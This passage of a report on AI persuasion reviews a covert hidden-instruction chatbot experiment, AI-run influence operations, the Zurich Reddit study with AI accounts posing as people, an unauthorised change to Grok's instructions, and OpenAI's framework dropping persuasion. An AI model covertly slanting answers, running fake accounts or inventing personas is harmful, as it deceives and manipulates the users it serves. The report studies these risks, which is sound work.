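The hidden instruction was deliberately restrained, letting the chatbot raise a basic income only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. It then added one or two sentences for its side, at most once per conversation. For example, someone who opposed a basic income and asked which jobs AI might replace could get a normal answer, followed by a remark that a regular payment would give people time to retrain.

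Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the issue to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. It is also a policy that an AI company might want to promote as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

After eight weeks, the hidden instruction had shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On the hypothetical ballot, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The hidden instruction's effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Plausible values range from 0 to 0.069 standard deviations for opinion, and from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7 on the ballot.

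The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. The covert arguments were spread over eight weeks, so people had time to forget the early ones.

The researchers also asked one of the three basic income questions in seven weekly surveys. They detected no effect in any of them, and the estimates, which ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, did not clearly rise over time. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether small amounts of persuasion add up, and it gives no sign that they do. But after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so little persuasion could have accumulated by the time of most of the surveys.

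### Why the covert effect was so small

The platform used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, both of which were persuasive when the researchers tested them before the launch. In open conversations about a basic income with 1,000 people from a survey panel, DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

Part of the explanation is that the message often didn't reach people. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it. After five weeks most had not, so the researchers added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. They did this for all three groups, so the comparison stayed fair. The share of the covert group who had encountered the subject rose to 60%, which the researchers estimate would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks. Even then, the chatbot mentioned a basic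 income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

Most political issues would offer fewer opportunities for persuasion than the economy. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

To estimate the effect on people the message reached, the researchers counted those who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people to whom the chatbot never argued its side. Dividing instead by the 60% who encountered the subject at all gives a slightly lower figure. That group is larger because the chatbot sometimes mentioned a basic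 income without arguing its side.

Even among the people it reached, covert persuasion was only about a fifth as effective as the open conversation. Limited reach alone would have cut the effect by about half, from 0.36 to 0.18, but the overall effect was less than a fifth of 0.18.

The message was probably weak because it was too short to include many of the facts that seem to make models persuasive. The sentences that mentioned a basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation.

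Some of the effect may also have worn off. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the figure for the whole group. The estimate fell to 0.09 when Velez and colleagues included openings from the whole week before the survey. They don't treat the difference as causal, because these people may differ from the others in ways unrelated to timing.

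The direction of the argument may also have mattered. Opponents of a basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it, while supporters moved only 0.022 away from it. The chatbot found fewer natural opportunities to argue against the policy, and it often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubt.

The effect didn't grow with the number of persuasive conversations. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would later give the chatbot to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the first group was persuaded no more than the second. This range is narrow, so the result is only weak evidence about someone who hears the argument 20 times. People who had trusted the platform from the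 start moved further than those who had not (0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021), although this difference could be due to chance.

### Covert persuasion when the user is already on the subject

A test on the same platform in July, before the main experiment, had a clearer result. The researchers gave the chatbot a hidden instruction for conversations about social media, either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it.

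The one-sided version moved opinion 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had practically disappeared after nine. This test was less rigorous than the main experiment because the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

The chatbot hid its purpose in both cases, but the social media effect was more than twice as large as the basic income effect among people reached. Participants were already discussing social media but not basic income, so the chatbot could argue its case at length without seeming to change the subject. Covert persuasion may therefore be more dangerous when people ask a chatbot for help with a decision than when it has to wait for a chance to raise the subject.

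### What users noticed

Velez and colleagues designed the hidden instruction to avoid suspicion, but people in the covert group were still more likely than those who used the ordinary chatbot to feel that their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly an eighth of a point on a five-point scale.

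The differences were small, but so was the gain in persuasion. A company that tried this could lose some of its users' goodwill for a shift in opinion it could hardly detect.

However, the covert group did not trust the chatbot any less than the others did, and sent about as many messages. Their continued use is only weak evidence that they would have stayed with a commercial product, because the researchers paid them $4 for every week they had at least ten conversations.

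Arguing more forcefully would be easier to notice. When rating how much their chatbot tried to persuade them, people who used the openly persuasive one gave scores 1.55 standard deviations higher than people who had talked with a chatbot about autumn. Arguing more forcefully might also make the answers worse. The researchers took 437 opening messages from the covert conversations and generated a new reply to each with the instruction to persuade openly. A separate model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the covert reply higher in 67% of pairs.

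### How far the result applies

The experiment's design probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Basic income is a low-profile issue with supporters in both parties, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid participants to use the chatbot and steered them towards economic topics with added features.

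Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. A determined company could have its chatbot raise the subject more often or draw on biased sources, and could train the model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions. Its users might have relied on the chatbot for years rather than weeks, and they would have no reason to expect persuasion, whereas the study's consent form warned participants that they might encounter it.

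Fewer than one in a thousand of those invited enrolled, and the final sample was more Democratic and more politically engaged than the electorate. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because of the small effect, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. The eight-week experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that passing remarks in unrelated conversations do little, at least on this issue and over this period. Velez and colleagues point out that even an effect of this size could matter in a close election, and a company with many millions of users could produce it by changing a few lines of instructions.

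### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

A chatbot has the best chance to influence someone's politics when that person raises the subject, but most conversations are about something else. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations with its Claude chatbot, but only 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%.

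At these rates, a person who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. A similar share of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform, 0.74%, were about the midterms.

Averages over an ordinary week understate AI's opportunity to influence voters just before a vote. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. But in lower-profile contests, including judicial races and ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote.

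That pattern matters because voters are likely to have few fixed opinions in these contests. In their election experiments, Lin and colleagues found the largest effect on a state ballot measure. The effect of a slanted answer given on the day of the vote would also have almost no time to fade. The overall share of conversations that are political is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a local election, even if it is a reasonable guide on most days of the year.

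Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that users look for information rather than recommendations, and seek more of it near elections. It also relies on data from Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether people use other chatbots the same way.

Some voters leave much of the work of choosing a candidate to a chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. Campaign strategists have noticed this and begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots tend to draw on, such as bullet points. Outsiders may therefore be able to influence conversations that voters start, without controlling the chatbot. The eight-week experiment didn't test this kind of influence.

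### What it costs to reach a voter

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to persuade people to talk to one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what this would cost. They began with two survey experiments, in which Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 changed opinions about as much as campaign videos did. On one immigration question, support rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher after five weeks.

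The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including 5 cents for running the model. If each conversation has a 5% chance of changing someone's view for at least five weeks, persuading one voter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the cost, and recruiting them from a paid survey panel lowered it further.

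| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy, not someone who changes their vote.

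The chatbot's advantage depends almost entirely on the assumed effects. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect.

With the median answer, an advertisement would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14% of its original size, its cost would rise to between about $340 and $530. This adjustment may understate the chatbot's effect, because someone who chooses to have a conversation is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the effect, since people on the survey panel engaged more readily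 with the chatbot than people who came through Meta.

Newer models would narrow the cost gap but not close it. In the team's later immigration experiment, chatbots persuaded about one and a half times as many people as the advertisement did. If that ratio held for lasting effects, it would cut the chatbot's cost per person persuaded by about a third. The estimates therefore don't show that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply, and on the experts' median view they probably cost more.

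Another obstacle is getting enough people to talk to the chatbot. The Meta advertisement that offered payment appeared to 8,253 people, and only 73 of them (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to it. Showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults might produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be an upper limit, because people are more likely to respond to a university than to other advertisers. The survey panel had only about 110,000 active users in the US, enough for about 5,500 persuaded voters.

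These costs apply to campaigns and other outsiders. A company that runs a popular chatbot pays nothing extra to find its audience. Its obstacle is finding chances to persuade people in conversations about other things.

### Calls and texts

Campaigns can also contact voters instead of waiting for them to start a conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns in the 2026 midterms experimented with AI text messages, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them.

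In an experiment published in *PNAS*, an AI caller tried by telephone to change each person's view on government spending, either on national defence or on aid to the poor. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues recruited about 4,300 US adults through a survey company in May and June 2025, according to Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*.

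*The Sound of Persuasion* mainly sought to explain why earlier studies had often found women less politically persuasive than men. With human speakers, it is hard to separate the effect of a voice from what the person says and how they argue. According to the abstract, the researchers gave all the AI callers the same instructions and randomly assigned each a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. The voice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive they were. People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men.

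The experiment shows that a model can hold a live political conversation by phone, so it can reach people without their having to open an app or type. The participants had already joined a study, so the result doesn't show how many voters would answer an unexpected call from a machine and stay on the line. The experiment also compared AI callers only with one another, which leaves open whether AI is still more persuasive than skilled humans when it has to speak.

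### How people judge AI outreach

Many people dislike the idea of a campaign using AI to talk to them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would do the talking, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

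People judged the chatbot more harshly on almost every measure. On seven-point scales, they rated AI outreach less acceptable by 0.58 points in the US and 0.55 in the UK, and their opinion of the organisation behind it was worse by 0.55 and 0.48 points respectively. They also saw it as a somewhat greater threat to their freedom to form their own views, and were more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns.

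People also reacted worse to a campaign that openly tried to persuade them, whether through a human or a chatbot. The open intention to persuade increased the perceived threat to freedom by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in the UK, considerably more than the use of AI did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no extra penalty in either country for combining AI with persuasion, although they had expected one.

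Despite their disapproval, people were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a human. Willingness was low in both cases, averaging 3.6 out of 7 in the US and 3.8 in the UK. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward. Disapproval may therefore damage a campaign's reputation more than its reach.

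These were reactions to a short description, so they may not predict what people would do if a chatbot contacted them. The description also clearly disclosed any planned use of AI. In the first survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, on immigration, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that identified itself as an AI. A campaign would gain little persuasive power by hiding its use of AI, but it might still do so to protect its reputation.

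## What has been seen in elections and influence operations?

Campaigns, governments and companies already use AI to influence people outside experiments. Most of the public record covers how they use it, such as how many AI-generated advertisements a campaign paid for or how many fake accounts an operation ran. Less of it covers how many real people saw the material, and hardly any measures how many of those people changed their minds or their votes.

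### The 2024 elections

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in the national elections of 2023 and 2024, the first after ChatGPT's release. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects some of the forecasts, including a warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites a survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned that AI would be used to manipulate public opinion on a large scale.

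Afterwards, Simon and Altay reviewed the available counts of AI-generated content. Most were low.

| Place | Material examined | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content checked by fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Less than 1% |
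| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

The Alan Turing Institute looked for AI-generated disinformation that had gone viral, so its count is closer to a measure of reach. It found 16 cases in the UK general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined.

These counts are probably too low, since researchers can only count what they recognise as AI-generated. They may be able to spot a fake video, but they usually can't tell that a chatbot wrote a paragraph. Even so, the true shares would have to be many times higher for AI to account for most of the misinformation. Much of it consisted of real pictures with false captions or untrue statements by politicians, neither of which requires AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* adds that AI lowers the cost of producing misinformation but not of distributing it.

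The best-known case from this period is a fake audio clip that spread in Slovakia two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. In the clip, the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. It went viral and the candidate lost. Nobody measured how many votes the clip changed, though some commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake. Simon and Altay point to other likely causes of the result, including distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia.

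They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on the 2024 elections, but not subtler ones. They also ask for much better data.

### The 2026 US midterms

Campaigns used AI far more in the next American election, the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026) and had found 220 by mid-October (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Campaigns spent at least $187 million on such advertisements, and probably more, according to Tadepalli. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the advertisements (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

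Deck reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent about $62,000 in 2024. The multiple is so large mainly because that starting figure was so small. $187 million is also a small part of American campaign spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that advertisers spent $196 million in two weeks on the Ohio and Texas Senate races alone.

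Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage with generated pictures, while others made deepfakes, such as a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never gave. More than 70% of the videos did not disclose that they contained AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

The campaigns paid for these advertisements to be shown, so reach was not the main obstacle. At the 5 cents per viewer that Chen and colleagues assumed for YouTube, $187 million would buy about 3.7 billion views. This is a rough guide, because television prices differ.

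The evidence on votes is much weaker. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Texas Senate race. Tadepalli adds that campaigns admitted the ads had not been very effective. He argues that Republicans paid for most of the AI messages, so they should have done better than the polls predicted if those messages had changed many minds. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

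This makes it unlikely that AI advertisements gave Republicans a large hidden advantage, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, such as a wrong guess about who will vote. If the advertisements had won Republicans half a point, the party would still have lost badly, and nobody could have detected the gain in the results. Early advertisements might also have changed opinions before the last polls, which would then have included the effect.

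The midterms were also a poor test of the ability the experiments measured. In most of the experiments, a model chose the arguments and answered each person's objections, but people may have written the whole message of an AI-generated advertisement and used AI only for the pictures. A voter who ignores a fake video of a candidate might still respond to a chatbot that answers questions about taxes.

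A few campaigns tried chatbots by text message. Tadepalli cites one in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for at least an hour. Even if the chatbot moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average shift among all voters texted would be only 0.17 points. The reply rate is one campaign's own figure, but it is some of the most direct evidence that getting voters to respond is harder than persuading them.

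### Influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. AI companies learn about some of these because the operators use their models, and several companies publish reports on the accounts they close.

In April 2025, Anthropic described an unusual case in which a business selling covert influence to clients with various political interests used Claude to manage the work as well as to write posts. Moure and Strauss (2025) write in *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* that Claude ran dozens of fake accounts, and they compare its role to that of a project manager. Claude decided, for example, whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Anthropic reported that the fake accounts had interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but that none of their posts had gone viral.

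The figure of tens of thousands is a count of contacts rather than of people persuaded, since a fake account can like someone's post without giving them any reason to change their mind. The operators seem to have wanted long-lasting accounts that other users would see as normal, so a lack of viral posts doesn't show that they failed. Nobody outside the operation knows whether its clients got the results they paid for.

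OpenAI's June 2025 report describes an operation from China that the company named Sneer Review. The operation used ChatGPT to write short posts in several languages and then replies to them, so that real people seemed to be discussing the posts. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that most of the operations in the report had ended before they reached large audiences, and that using AI had not generally brought them more engagement.

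Operators had used the same trick earlier. OpenAI's first report of this kind, in 2024, covered five operations, and according to Tadepalli, many of them replied to their own posts because nobody else did. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised to rate how far an operation spreads. The lowest of its six categories is for an operation that stays within one community on one platform, and the highest for one that provokes a policy change or violence. A low score therefore means that an operation had little reach, and so little effect.

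Some suspected operations come to light without a company's report. Tadepalli mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, uncovered hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that they persuaded anyone, but this is his impression from reading social media, not a measurement.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the closest thing to a field test of covert AI persuasion on social media. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with millions of subscribers, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a mark called a delta to a reply that changes their view.

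The researchers secretly ran AI accounts on the forum for several months. According to Moure and Strauss, the system searched each poster's history for details such as age and background, then wrote a reply intended to persuade that person. Some accounts posed as people with invented life stories, including a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor.

When the experiment became public in April 2025, the forum's moderators and many users objected that nobody had agreed to take part. Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers withdrew their draft summary, and the university said they would not publish the results.

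The draft reported that the AI accounts changed people's views much more often than human commenters did. Other researchers can't check this without the data and the full methods. The comparison may also have favoured the AI, because the humans included anyone who commented, from careful debaters to people making jokes. Users give a delta as a courteous public acknowledgement soon after reading a reply, so it doesn't show that their change of view lasted. People on this forum have also asked for counterarguments, so the AI accounts didn't have to win their attention first.

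The experiment is better evidence about detection than about persuasion. Forum users who enjoy examining arguments did not expose the accounts, even though some accounts told false personal stories. The public learned about the accounts because the researchers disclosed them, which a propagandist would not do.

### Grok's claims about South Africa

The companies that control the chatbots that most people use can change what a chatbot tells all its users at once, as happened with Grok in May 2025. Campaigns and foreign governments do not control these chatbots.

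Grok publicly answers people who mention it in posts on X, the social network that Musk also owns. On 14 May, users who asked it about unrelated subjects began to receive replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a discredited claim that Musk had promoted. Users noticed at once because the replies were off topic, and they shared screenshots. The replies stopped within about a day.

xAI explained on 15 May that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation in the early hours of the previous day, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, to review changes to them more strictly and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

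Simon and Altay acknowledge that a company might steer its own chatbot for political reasons, but they expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts and to react strongly. The Grok episode fits this expectation, but it was about as obvious as such an attempt could be. If Grok had made the same claims only when people asked about South Africa, each answer might have looked like an ordinary mistake. Users could also compare Grok's replies because they were public, whereas most conversations with chatbots are private. The hidden instruction that Velez and colleagues tested took effect only when the subject was relevant, and it made users only slightly more suspicious.

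There is no good estimate of how many people saw or believed Grok's replies. The episode shows that one person with access can easily change a widely used chatbot, and that people quickly notice when the result is absurd.

### Does the lack of visible effects mean the danger is small?

Tadepalli argues that AI is probably less persuasive in the real world than in experiments, at least when current models are used for political persuasion. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use models that out-persuade experts in experiments, so if these models worked as well outside the laboratory, he reasons, they should have produced visible results by now. He thinks they haven't because participants in experiments have already volunteered their attention and tend to trust the AI, while a real campaigner has to win both. Simon gives a similar explanation and adds that changing a view someone already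 holds is harder still.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals in the real world. He holds this view tentatively because he thinks AI's persuasive abilities are much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

One reply is that a campaign could decide a close election and still have an effect too small to detect. Suppose it shifts half a percentage point of the vote. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two randomly assigned groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and a real election has no control group.

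Human campaigners face the same difficulty. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on votes in American general elections. In another study, researchers showed 1.7 million voters an average of 754 advertisements over eight months and found only a minimal effect. Yet parties still spend billions of dollars on campaigns. If the effects of decades of human persuasion are this hard to detect in votes, it is not surprising that no AI effect is visible after one or two elections.

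This reply explains how AI could tip a close race unnoticed, but not how it could change the views of a whole population without being noticed. An average shift of 10 points, as in the experiments, would show up in any decent series of polls, so the record is good evidence that no shift of that size has happened.

Successful covert operations may also stay hidden. Companies report the operations they catch, which may be the careless ones, and they can't monitor people who run open models on their own computers. The Reddit experiment is evidence that this can happen. Still, secrecy limits how large an operation can be, because anyone trying to sway millions of people needs many accounts or very popular ones, and both attract attention. It would also be unreasonable to treat every lack of evidence as a sign of a well-hidden operation. The possibility of hidden operations is a reason to be uncertain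 about small and medium-sized ones, not to believe that large ones are succeeding.

The reply that I find hardest to dismiss would be that campaigns have barely begun to use the ability in question.

Simon and Altay report that in 2024 most American campaign teams used AI only for low-stakes tasks, such as drafting emails and social media posts. The models that beat expert persuaders in experiments came later, so the 2024 elections provide no evidence about them. Republican strategists told Javaid (2026, *Postmortem of AI ads*) after the midterms that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements. Javaid also writes that the data AI companies collected in 2026 will help aim future advertisements at very narrow audiences, although experiments suggest that tailoring political messages adds little.

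More experience won't necessarily help campaigns get voters' attention. They can quickly learn to write better instructions for a chatbot, but that would do little to reach the 98% of voters who never answered the text message. Getting voters' attention would be easier if people came to rely on chatbots for political advice, because voters would start the conversations themselves. In that case the companies that run the chatbots would gain more influence than the campaigns.

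The lack of visible effects is therefore fairly strong evidence against large shifts in public opinion so far, but weaker evidence about close races or about a chatbot that its owner has quietly slanted. It is almost no evidence about harm to individuals. Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, and a fraudster who talks one person out of their savings does serious damage that polls don't measure.

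## Why do some safety frameworks rate manipulation below other dangers?

With so little evidence from outside experiments, AI companies have had to judge how dangerous manipulation could become, and they have moved in opposite directions. OpenAI at first tracked persuasion alongside biological weapons, then dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind left manipulation out of its early frameworks and added it in September 2025.

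### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded persuasion by the kind of human work a model could match. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes much effort, such as talking to voters one at a time, but a model could produce it at almost no cost.

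| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Very little effect, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | As persuasive as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a typical person | Significant help for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
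| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to keep developing it only if the risk was high or lower. The persuasion category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access).

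Some models have since beaten elite debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations, which makes them more persuasive than the typical person OpenAI used as the benchmark for its medium level. Nobody can say whether they have reached the high level, because OpenAI didn't define its benchmark for that level, a country-wide change agent, or explain how to compare a model with one. OpenAI itself called its levels speculative.

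### The April 2025 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a path by which the capability would lead to severe harm |
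| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | There is a plausible scenario in which the harm would be severe |
| Net new | The tools of 2021 could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or no feasible remedy could prevent it |

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

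OpenAI states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but does not say which criteria they fail. It adds that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its own contributions include support for C2PA, an industry standard for recording where digital content came from, and for state laws on the same subject. It also relies on its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, which forbids using them to manipulate political views. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also mentions restrictions on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

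The new framework has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to this list and explained why, but it left persuasion off both lists.

Parts of the old persuasion category remain under other names. The research category for long-range autonomy includes social engineering, and the one for undermining safeguards includes deception. OpenAI therefore still studies whether a model could trick people in order to carry out a cyberattack or escape oversight. The framework no longer covers a model's ability to change what large numbers of people believe and do.

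### Which criterion does persuasion fail?

OpenAI's wording suggests that it excludes persuasion because of severity, since the sentence that does so refers to the definition of severe harm. That definition covers deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. If a party won an election through mass deception, the result itself would not count as severe harm, however much it damaged democracy. Fraud does cause financial losses, but criminals would have to repeat the $25 million theft from Arup 8,000 times to reach $200 billion.

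Persuasion could still cause thousands of deaths, for example by convincing people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic or by inciting ethnic violence. These examples meet OpenAI's plausibility criterion, which requires only an identifiable path to harm. A model at the critical level of the 2023 framework would also easily meet the severity criterion. Persuasion fails the severity criterion only if such a model is too remote to plan for, or if the paths from today's models to mass deaths are too speculative.

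OpenAI accepts a fairly speculative path to harm for AI self-improvement. It says that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", without describing a particular disaster. One difference from manipulation is that such an acceleration might leave the company unable to control its own models, so nobody could repair the damage. But OpenAI doesn't compare the two risks or explain why an indirect path is enough for self-improvement but not for manipulation.

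The difficulty of measuring the risk is a stronger reason to exclude manipulation. Experiments can show how far a model moves opinions, but OpenAI requires tests that track the potential for severe harm. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, a hidden instruction to persuade had less than a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. In the petition experiments, a model's effect on attitudes did little to predict its effect on what people did. Tests for biological weapons are also indirect, since they check whether a model can supply the information needed at each stage of making one. But anyone who makes a weapon has to go through those stages, whereas nobody knows how large a shift in a survey would indicate that severe harm is possible.

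However, OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. That describes persuasion well, so being hard to measure can't explain why persuasion isn't among them.

Whether persuasion is "net new" depends on the outcome. Propaganda and fraud are ancient, but the criterion also covers outcomes that used to cost much more. The canvassers who competed against AI earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a typical 14-minute conversation, while Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation to run a model. They also spent $3.63 on advertising for each person who agreed to chat, so a campaign's total costs fall much less than the cost of conversation. The criterion fits better where the persuader already has an audience, as a chatbot company does, or where conversation is most of the work, as in a romance scam that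 takes months.

Persuasion meets the last criterion in some cases but arguably not in others. When it changes someone's political opinion, most of the change fades within months, and other people can argue back in the meantime. But victims of fraud rarely recover their money, and a country can't easily rerun an election. OpenAI's remark about societal solutions suggests that the company thinks feasible remedies exist.

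The case for including persuasion among the tracked capabilities is therefore weak, mainly because nobody has a test that predicts severe harm. But leaving it out of the Research Categories is much harder to justify under OpenAI's own definitions.

### The critics and the best reply

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz immediately criticised the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calling OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but said that this did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He cited the critical level of the 2023 framework to show what the company had stopped tracking. He objected in particular that persuasion was no longer even a Research Category. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best things about the first framework, because similar frameworks at other companies left it out.

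Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected other reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought the downgrade was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said the downgrade ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems approached it.

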